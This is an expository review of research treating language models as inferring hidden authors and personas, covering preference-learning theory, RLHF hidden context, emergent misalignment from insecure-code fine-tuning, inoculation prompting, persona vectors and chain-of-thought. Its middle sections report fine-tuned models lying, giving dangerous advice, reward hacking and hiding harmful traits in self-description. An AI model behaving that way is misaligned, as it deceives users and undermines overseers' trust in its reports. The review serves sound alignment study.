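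The trained network generated articles in roughly the right proportions. Of its samples, 31% were consistent with a type-A author, 33% with a type-B author and 36% only with a type-O author. One stray proposition is enough to turn a type-A article into a type-O article, so occasional errors could explain the small excess of type O. The samples contradicted one another as much as the encyclopedia's articles did, but most were individually coherent.

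A linear probe on the network's representation of the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. This may be close to the best possible accuracy. If each proposition is one token and the sets do not overlap, one in sixteen type-O authors will draw the first five propositions from the same set, so even an ideal observer would be right only 97.9% of the time.

Andreas tested whether the network used this information by setting its initial hidden state to the average representation from type-A articles. The network then produced type-A propositions in 89% of samples and type-O propositions in the rest.

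The experiment supports both claims for beliefs, but these authors have no goals beyond listing what they believe. The inference is also unusually easy because there are only three types and every sentence gives evidence about the type.

### Evidence from natural text

Like the encyclopedia, product reviews have authors who disagree with one another, but each review is usually coherent. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data did not include the star ratings, but one of the network's units, now known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

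The accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network had inferred a hidden attitude, because reviewers usually express their attitude openly. A classifier based on short word sequences reached 91.87% on the same film reviews. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, another such classifier slightly outperformed the network's representation, 95.64% to 95.22%. Radford and colleagues obtained a more informative result by holding the unit at a positive or negative value. The network then generated reviews with the corresponding sentiment, although some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences.

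Andreas also reviews evidence from larger models. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas studied the pretrained transformers BART and T5 on text adventures and descriptions of laboratory procedures. Linear probes recovered the states of objects with up to 97% accuracy, including states that the text only implied. When the researchers edited the representation of a full beaker so that it encoded an empty one, the models stopped generating instructions to pour from it.

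The evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the web is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed the answers, so the models must have contained some correct information that was missing from their default answers. However, the helpful prompt stated the professor's goal, so the result shows that a stated goal affects the output but does not show that a model can infer an unstated one. The persona selection model later applied the idea of an inferred author to chat assistants.

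More recent research has looked for information about who wrote a text. In *Layered Insights* (2025), Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues found that combining all the layers of a pretrained transformer helps a system identify authors in unfamiliar kinds of text, and that different layers specialise in different features of style. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that simple classifiers could often predict the personality type, country or gender of Reddit users from numerical representations of their comments, though the classifiers' success varied with the community and the attribute.

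Such traits may be visible in word choice alone, in which case a successful probe is weak evidence of what a language model has inferred. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore compares probes for authorship with classifiers that use only letter and word sequences, surface statistics such as sentence length, or the model's input before any processing. Its main claim is that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, changes how models read out what they represent. A model can therefore contain information about an author without using it well.

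### One choice, many explanations

A network could identify the encyclopedia's authors because each type writes differently. Beliefs and desires are harder to separate because they affect a person's choices only in combination.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing confidently. Alice may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. Suppose that if she calls, she wins 100 if her hand is better and loses 100 if it is worse, and that folding is worth zero. The table shows what a rational Alice would do.

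| What Alice wants | Her probability of having the better hand | Value of calling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | 0.9 | +80 | Call |
| To win money | 0.2 | −60 | Fold |
| Bob to win | 0.9 | −80 | Fold |
| Bob to win | 0.2 | +60 | Call |

If the four cases were equally likely before Alice called, her call rules out two of them but leaves the probability that she wants money at one half. An observer who learned what she believed about the cards could work out what she wanted. Observers can also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand. Similarly, a longer document may reveal an author's beliefs and so help identify the author's desires.

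These methods work only if Alice reliably chooses what serves her desires. They also require the competing explanations to predict different behaviour in at least one situation. Otherwise, as with the writers who calculated on paper or with a pocket calculator, no one can tell from the text which explanation is true, and pretraining does not favour the true one.

### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation but not how rational the person is. They call this behaviour the person's policy, π. A reward function, R, describes what the person wants, and a planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function together fit the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

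For any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner that produces π when given R, because a planner can ignore R and always output π. Even an observer who knows the behaviour perfectly therefore can't infer anything about the reward function without assuming something about the planner.

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they describe three explanations that are nearly as short as any program for the behaviour itself:

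- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the observed behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner maximises this reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and the planner minimises this reward.

Another problem is that a sensible explanation still fits the behaviour when its signs are reversed. If Alice wants money and pursues it fairly well, her behaviour fits equally well with a desire to lose money combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of what she wants. The reversed explanation needs only a slightly longer program.

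The paper also conjectures that a sensible explanation is more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the strength of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate or wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures and individuals. One objection is that human behaviour is itself complicated, so a sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce it. The argument would also seem to apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity works well even though a "law" that lists every event is a degenerate explanation of the universe.

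The comparison with physics is only partly convincing. Any explanation that fits is good enough for predicting events or behaviour. But someone who wants to help Alice has to know which part of the explanation is her desire, and the reversed explanation makes the same predictions while giving her the opposite desire. Simplicity might slightly favour the correct explanation. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability and the reversal adds three bits, the original is eight times as likely as its reverse. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, so this is a fragile basis for deciding what someone wants.

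Another response is to accept the result and supply the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely infer one another's preferences and often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes assuming that a person's reward function is known for some tasks. An algorithm can then learn the person's biases on those tasks and use them to infer rewards on others. Andreas similarly suggests annotating a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals to train language models.

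Irrational behaviour can even be informative if the observer knows the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever rewards are nearby, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

Web text may also supply some of the missing assumptions, since people often write about what they or others wanted and why they failed to get it. A language model can learn from such passages how people usually attribute motives, but the passages cannot prove that these conventions are correct. The formal argument treats the statements as more behaviour, which a sufficiently strange planner could also produce from different preferences.

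### Hidden context in preference data

Hidden beliefs and desires also matter after pretraining, when developers train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of responses, a preference model learns to give each response a score, and the developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard preference model assumes that the probability of choosing response a over response b depends only on their scores, u(a) and u(b):

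P(a chosen over b) = e^{u(a)} / (e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)})

People's choices between responses depend partly on who they are, what they know and how they understood the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context if it affects the choices but is not an input to the preference model. They prove that when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting measure that here is a response's average probability of winning a comparison. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, so responses that win more often get higher scores.

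The proof of one of their results contains a numerical example, recast here as three groups of people who judge a long, a medium and a short answer.

| | Long answer | Medium answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

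The long answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The medium answer beats the short one 90% of the time and the long one 40% of the time. If an answer's comparison with itself counts as one half, the long answer's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.57, and the medium answer's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.60. The preference model therefore ranks the medium answer first, even though most people prefer the long answer and the long answer's average value is more than twice as high.

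Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. The researchers imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The preference model learns to omit the grant, although the information is extremely valuable to the minority who need it.

A better algorithm cannot always recover the average value from such data. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. If the second answer's values were instead 1 and −3, its average would be −1, but people would still split evenly between the two answers, so the data would be identical. However, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the average values when hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every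 answer.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained preference models that output a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. They tested the method on comparisons in which half the judgements concerned helpfulness and half concerned harmlessness, without identifying which was which. They had to relabel part of the data with GPT-3.5 because the original prompts largely revealed the criterion. A standard preference model preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, designed to make a chatbot break its rules. One of the new models, using the low end of its score distributions, did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

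These results are about preference data and do not carry over directly to pretraining. A preference model is trained on pooled, anonymous choices and gives each response a single score for everyone. A document usually contains many sentences by the same author, so a language model can infer something about that author and adjust its predictions. The network trained on the encyclopedia learned to continue type-A and type-B authors each in their own way, rather than averaging them.

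### A model's own output as evidence

When a language model starts to generate a document, the author is still undetermined. Andreas points out that information about the author enters gradually, as the model samples each token and adds it to the text it is continuing.

If the network from the first arithmetic example generates a wrong answer, for instance, it continues the text as a writer who was guessing would. This is correct for generating realistic documents, because a writer who makes one error is more likely to make others. It is incorrect when the hidden variable is a fact about the world that the model's own output provides no evidence about.

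Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices that omit the prize's location correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that whoever opens a box always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

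The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the expert's action and the outcome. The researchers correct the error by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), rather than as an observation. Let θ be the hidden variable, a the action and o the observed outcome. The two posteriors are

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a)

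The second formula omits p(a | θ), the evidence that the action would have provided if an expert had chosen it. The model can still learn from the outcome of its action, but not from having chosen it.

The error can persist even when the model gets feedback. In another example, a model imitates an expert who plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model tries arm 3 and wins nothing. The odds that arm 3 is best should fall to a third of what they were. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies the odds by six, so they double instead. In three sample runs of twenty rounds, two of the models that made this mistake kept returning to a wrong arm. All three models that treated their choices as interventions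 ended up mostly playing the best one.

For a chatbot, θ might be the user's intention. The user's messages are evidence about it, but the chatbot's replies are not, except through the user's reactions to them. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer corrects it. They also warn that if a model's text ends up in a later training set, training on it will reinforce the model's errors.

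Applying the correction requires knowing whether the facts determine the text or the text determines the facts. In a news report, the sentence depends on the facts, so generating it should not change the probabilities a model assigns to them. In a short story, the sentence "The prize was in the left box" puts the prize there, and the model should treat its location as settled. The same statistical relationship between words and facts can hold in both cases, so the statistics alone do not determine which rule applies.

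A model can learn the correction if an expert who knows θ is available during training. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action. The researchers call this counterfactual teaching. It does not work with recorded data alone, and pretraining text consists almost entirely of such data. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, and another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a situation with a different θ. More data of the same kind does not solve this, and the researchers describe it as an open problem.

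The size of the error depends on how much information the model already has about θ. If the prompt states where the prize is, the model's own choice adds no false evidence, and both formulas give the same prediction. Similarly, a chatbot's own replies can do little to distort its inference about what the user wants if the request is detailed, but if the request is vague, its first reply can become the main evidence for how it interprets the rest of the conversation.

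## Personas in pretraining data and the trained assistant

A base model can continue text by any kind of author it has learned to imitate, but a chatbot has to answer as one consistent character. Developers therefore follow pretraining with post-training, in which the model learns to write the "Assistant" side of a dialogue with a user. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant.

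A persona is the set of traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's text. Marks et al. credit the idea to Andreas's model of authors and to several later writers. They distinguish the Assistant, a character with goals and beliefs, from the network that generates its text. They propose predicting a chatbot's behavior by working out what the Assistant is like.

### Post-training as an update about a character

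The theory predicts how training on one task will affect behaviour on others. Given a prompt x and a response y, the question is what sort of character would respond to x with y, and the prediction is that training on the pair will make the Assistant more like that character. If z is the Assistant's persona, Bayes' rule expresses this as

p(z | x, y) ∝ p(z) p(y | x, z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each persona before training on the example.

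Marks and colleagues describe this Bayesian view in words. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, would work roughly like conditioning the pretrained model on the training examples. They consider this view somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Treating the persona as a document-level latent is an interpretation of their account, and it requires changing the picture of pretraining, in which each document may have a new author. In post-training, what the model learns from one dialogue has to carry over to the next, as if the same author had written the Assistant's part in all of them. The update therefore changes the starting probabilities for every later dialogue.

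*R²A* (2026) describes a trained model's responses with a formula that has the form of a posterior predictive in which the persona is the latent variable. The formula describes behaviour and does not require the network to have separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the Assistant wrote code with security flaws that users had not asked for and that it did not mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

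The persona selection model's explanation is that someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than average to be malicious. Suppose the Assistant is initially careful with probability 0.90, careless with probability 0.09 and malicious with probability 0.01, and that these characters put unrequested flaws into 1%, 20% and 80% of their answers, respectively. The table shows the posterior after training.

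| Character | Before training | After one unrequested flaw | After two unrequested flaws | After any number of requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to show students what to avoid, and all three personas are equally likely to write it. The response therefore provides no evidence about which persona the Assistant is.

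One objection is that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. In the example, carelessness is still the most likely explanation after one flaw. Malice becomes more likely after further flaws only because the malicious character adds them four times as often. If both characters added flaws equally often, malice would stay one-ninth as probable as carelessness, however many examples the model saw. The theory does not specify these probabilities, so it would also have been consistent with a model that became merely careless. Marks's group cite a less ambiguous case, in which models that learned to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct around 1880.

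Betley's group included two control datasets. One had secure answers to the same coding prompts. The other had the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason. As the theory predicts, neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on four models. Another model scored the answers to open-ended questions for alignment, from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code and was 94 after training on secure code. Insecure code lowered the scores of two Qwen models from 93 to 61 and from 89 to 54, but secure code also lowered them, to 82 and 84. Fine-tuning itself therefore accounts for part of the drop in some models.

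The theory also implies that narrow training on good behaviour should have broad benefits. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on safe responses about harassment and illegal activity improved a model's behaviour across many kinds of safety problem, including some that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. A model trained on responses that judged actions by their consequences also came to agree more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

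The size of the effect fits exact Bayesian updating less well. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open-weight models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. An ideal observer using probabilities like those in the table would be practically certain of malice after far fewer examples. The models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated questions, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. These rates could reflect a malicious character that behaves well most of the time, or an update much weaker than exact conditioning.

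### Prompts that explain the behaviour

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the effect of requested flaws into a training method. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but the method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. They suggest that the prompt explains away the apparent malice, so the Assistant's general character does not have to change.

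The method's success depends on the prompt's wording. A prompt that described subtle coding errors worked, but a similar one that only mentioned writing code did not. The method also worked on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset had also caused some misalignment, which doesn't clearly fit the explanation because odd tastes aren't obviously evidence of malice. Tan and colleagues propose that the model still detects malign intent in the data, but this makes the theory harder to test.

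They also describe a mechanism that does not involve characters. If the prompt already makes a response likely, the loss on that response is small, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 often wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The two explanations overlap, since a Bayesian observer also learns little from a response it already expected.

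Dubiński and colleagues found that these interventions can leave misalignment in place for some prompts. GPT-4.1 trained on requested insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions resembled the training prompts. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%. When trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a prompt asked it to format its answer like code.

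The experiment with mixed data fits the latent-variable account well, because the training data contained two kinds of dialogue and a request for code is evidence about which kind the model is continuing. Other results fit less well. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly removed this behaviour when the prompt was absent, but it returned almost every time the prompt was present. It also returned at substantial rates with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Models responding only to the meaning of that instruction should have adopted the persona less often, so they had probably linked it partly to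 the wording.

### Persona directions in the activations

If post-training selects an existing persona, the network should already represent that persona after pretraining. Marks's group cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into more interpretable components, called features. One feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. It was more active in emergently misaligned models, and strengthening it increased misalignment while weakening it reduced misalignment.

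Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of their fine-tuning runs had produced. Weakening a feature in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. Only a fifth of the features they picked out as promising could induce misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

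They then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. This would be expected if the model is inferring the Assistant's character, because the pairs show the Assistant behaving harmfully rather than a villain in a story. The pairs also differed from the documents in phrasing, which may have contributed to the result.

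In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such representations in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At 17 points in its training, they had the model write about a character with a given trait, such as evil, and about one with the opposite trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Adding it to the activations should make the model's text express the trait more strongly.

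Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model, though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. The evil vector reached its full effect early in pretraining, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. In post-training, the evil and sycophantic vectors lost most of their effect during training on pairs of better and worse responses. A later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed little.

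These experiments show that pretrained networks represent traits that later affect the Assistant, but they are weaker evidence that post-training works by inference over those traits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters, shifted activations along a misaligned persona direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. If only the evidence in the data mattered, the two methods should have selected the same persona.

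### Inconsistent and collapsing personas

One might also expect a malicious persona to describe itself consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The models trained on bad medical, risky financial and extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials.

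The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned description. Yet when given ten attempts at each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively. When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own response from a pair, it correctly identified 97% of its harmless responses but only 14% of its harmful ones.

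Saying that a saboteur would deny being one makes the explanation compatible with both confession and denial, so it predicts neither. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that training can raise the probability of harmful traits without changing the traits that govern self-description. In their preliminary analysis, these two sets of traits corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. If so, the latent variable would be a set of partly independent traits rather than one complete character chosen from a list.

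Costa and Vicente propose a different addition to the theory, persona-model collapse. Collapse damages p(y | x, z), each persona's way of responding, so the network becomes worse at keeping characters distinct and consistent. Selecting a darker persona, by contrast, changes only p(z).

Each model played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about morality ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A measure of how repeatable a character's answers to the same question were also fell, by an average across the four models of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. The models trained on insecure code showed no statistically detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so a broad loss of ability is unlikely to explain these changes.

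The pattern also differed from that of a toxic character. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters, whereas most of the insecure models, which had no role to play, rated these values highly along with everything else.

The evidence for collapse inside the network is weaker. The researchers measured how many directions effectively account for the differences among 1,000 personas in the activations of Qwen3-235B. In the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point, and each was run only once. Costa and Vicente accept that selection and collapse can happen together. Since fine-tuning on secure code also caused much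 of the instability, their results support the view that harmful data does some damage beyond that of fine-tuning in general.

### Behaviour that personas may not explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the network only simulates the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network has goals and plays the Assistant to achieve them. In between, it might have a simple mechanism that switches between personas, and this switching could serve a goal that none of the personas has.

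For example, a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics might simulate a knowledgeable character who lies, or switch to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Both characters would give the same denials, so one cannot tell from the denials alone which the model has learned.

One of their experiments counts against the view that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. The model completed it with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1%. The pretrained version typically gave the two sides about equal probability, as a good predictor of coin flips should. The Assistant's preferences may have affected the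 text the model wrote for other speakers, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

Longer reinforcement learning could make personas less important. It rewards results, and networks have used it to learn superhuman chess and Go without any human examples. If training rewards behaviour that no persona from pretraining would show, the model has to learn something new, because updating the prior is not enough. Marks's group expect much longer post-training to create more opportunities for this, although reusing personas may remain the easiest way to earn the reward. Their impression, which they do not support with a measurement, is that the theory did not become less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

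### Writing a persona into the corpus

If the Assistant inherits its character from pretraining, developers could put the character they want into the pretraining data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026). They wrote a constitution setting out the values of the desired assistant. Another language model then wrote short first-person reactions to web documents as an assistant with those values.

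The researchers added these reflections to about 10% of documents: every document that a classifier rated as harmful, and a random sample of harmless ones with the same total number of tokens. Each reflection appeared at a random point in the document, after a special marker for the change of speaker, and responded only to the text before it. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training data. Other methods add inferred reasoning behind a document, but these reflections come from a new speaker whose values the researchers chose.

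The models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and those with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion. Some models saw reflections throughout pretraining, and others only in its final stage. Both groups trained on the same words, except that the late group saw the annotated documents one extra time, only as context for the reflections. All models then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written to match the persona.

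The main test used moral dilemmas in which one of two options was risky or deceptive. None of the training data targeted these dilemmas. Models trained with early reflections made risky choices less often than those trained with late ones, by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. The advantage of early reflections over ordinary pretraining grew from about 2 points to 18, so late reflections gave no benefit on this test. On the harder questions about the constitution, the advantage of early over late reflections grew from about 7 points to 14.

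Bayes' rule alone does not predict this difference, because the posterior from a set of independent documents does not depend on their order. The advantage of early exposure must come from how networks learn. The growth with scale is hard to attribute because the larger models had both more parameters and more data. Two scales are also too few to establish a trend. The researchers scored the dilemmas by the probabilities the models gave each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

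Timing mattered less for jailbreaks. All the models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the models without reflections, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals that the model learns in post-training.

Two further results help show whether the models had learned a persona or only some facts about ethics. In smaller-scale tests, third-person reflections did little or nothing to help models follow the constitution, which suggests that the first-person voice matters. The researchers also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models with early reflections still cited that article at 21% of their usual rate on average, while models with ordinary pretraining never did. Their knowledge of that article must have come from pretraining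 and carried over to the Assistant.

That transfer depended on post-training with answers in the persona's style. When the researchers used the original answers from public datasets instead, the advantage on moral dilemmas mostly did not appear. With answers in the persona's style, raising the share of safety examples from none to 60% had little effect on the dilemma results. Using the same speaker marker in pretraining and post-training also made little difference. In terms of the latent variable, pretraining made the desired persona available, but the post-training dialogues still had to provide evidence that the Assistant was that persona.

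Minder's group conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. This goes beyond their evidence, which comes from supervised fine-tuning of small models. They leave open whether the link between the Assistant and the persona would survive reinforcement learning, on which some developers spend about as much computation as on pretraining. Even further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened every model's values, although the models with early reflections kept their lead. The success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

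## Related facts that never appear in the same document

A hidden variable can also link two facts that no document states together. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France usually doesn't mention the capital's climate. The question "What is the climate of France's capital?" doesn't mention Paris, which links the two pages. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) use this example in *Why think step by step?* to explain why language models often answer better after writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. They attribute the benefit to the locality of training data, meaning that each document covers a few closely related things and different documents overlap. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" splits the question into two, each answerable from a single document.

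Suppose that A, B and C are variables with values 0 and 1, that A influences B, and that B influences C:

P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9, P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.9, P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.1

Some documents record A and B, others record B and C, and none records A and C. Marginalising over B gives

P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The network is never trained to predict C directly from A. The loss depends only on prefixes that occur in the documents, so it doesn't depend on what the network would output for C after seeing only A. The network might give both values of C a probability of 0.5, or it might output the marginal probability of C, which is how often C is 1 in the documents that record it. If C is 1 in 20% of those documents, the marginal probability is 0.2.

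The documents contain enough information to improve on both guesses. Suppose that A is 1 half the time and that P(B=1 | A=0) is 0.1. Both guesses are then 0.5, but the recorded pairs imply that P(C=1 | A=1) is between 0.8 and 1. Deriving the exact figure of 0.82 requires also assuming that A influences C only through B.

### The reasoning-gap theorem

Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this argument for chains of any length, when the training data contain only pairs of neighbouring variables. The theorem concerns the predictor q that minimises

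R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy loss on the training distribution p. H(u, q) is the loss on sequences drawn from the uniform distribution u, and it pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities. The researchers call it entropy regularisation.

Let q_D be the direct prediction for two variables that are not neighbours. Let q_S be the prediction after sampling a value for each variable between them, one at a time, from the same predictor. If P is the true conditional probability, the theorem states that

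(average of q_S − P)² < (q_D − P)²

The risk has one part that favours the true probability and one that favours the uniform probability. Both parts apply to neighbouring variables, so the best prediction for them is a mixture of the two probabilities. Only the uniform part applies to variables that never occur together, so the best direct prediction is uniform. Linking the neighbours' predictions along the chain gives another mixture, λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × uniform probability, with λ between 0 and 1. Its squared error is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct prediction. The difference between the two errors is the reasoning gap.

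If each neighbouring prediction gives the truth a weight of 0.8, for example, the network's 0.9 becomes 0.82 and its 0.1 becomes 0.18. Reasoning through B then gives 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or 0.70. This is still below the true value of 0.82, but its squared error is only 13% of the squared error from predicting 0.5.

The theorem depends heavily on the uniform term, which the ordinary pretraining loss does not contain. Without it, the predictions for neighbours would be exact, and reasoning through B would give exactly 0.82. But predictors that answered 0.1, 0.5 or 0.82 directly would all have the same loss, so the loss would not determine the direct answer. Direct prediction therefore fails in the theorem because of the added term, and experiments are needed to find out what real networks do with unseen pairs.

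The proof also assumes that, for any two variables, the probabilities of a given outcome of one sum to one over the values of the other, as 0.9 and 0.1 do. Otherwise a uniform guess can be right by coincidence. If B is 1 with probability 1/3 after A=1, and C is then 1 with probability 0.9 when B=1 and 0.3 when B=0, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.5. Reasoning through B with the same 80% mixtures gives 0.52, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers note that they could relax this assumption if predictions shrank towards the marginal probabilities instead of towards a uniform guess.

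### Experiments with Bayes nets

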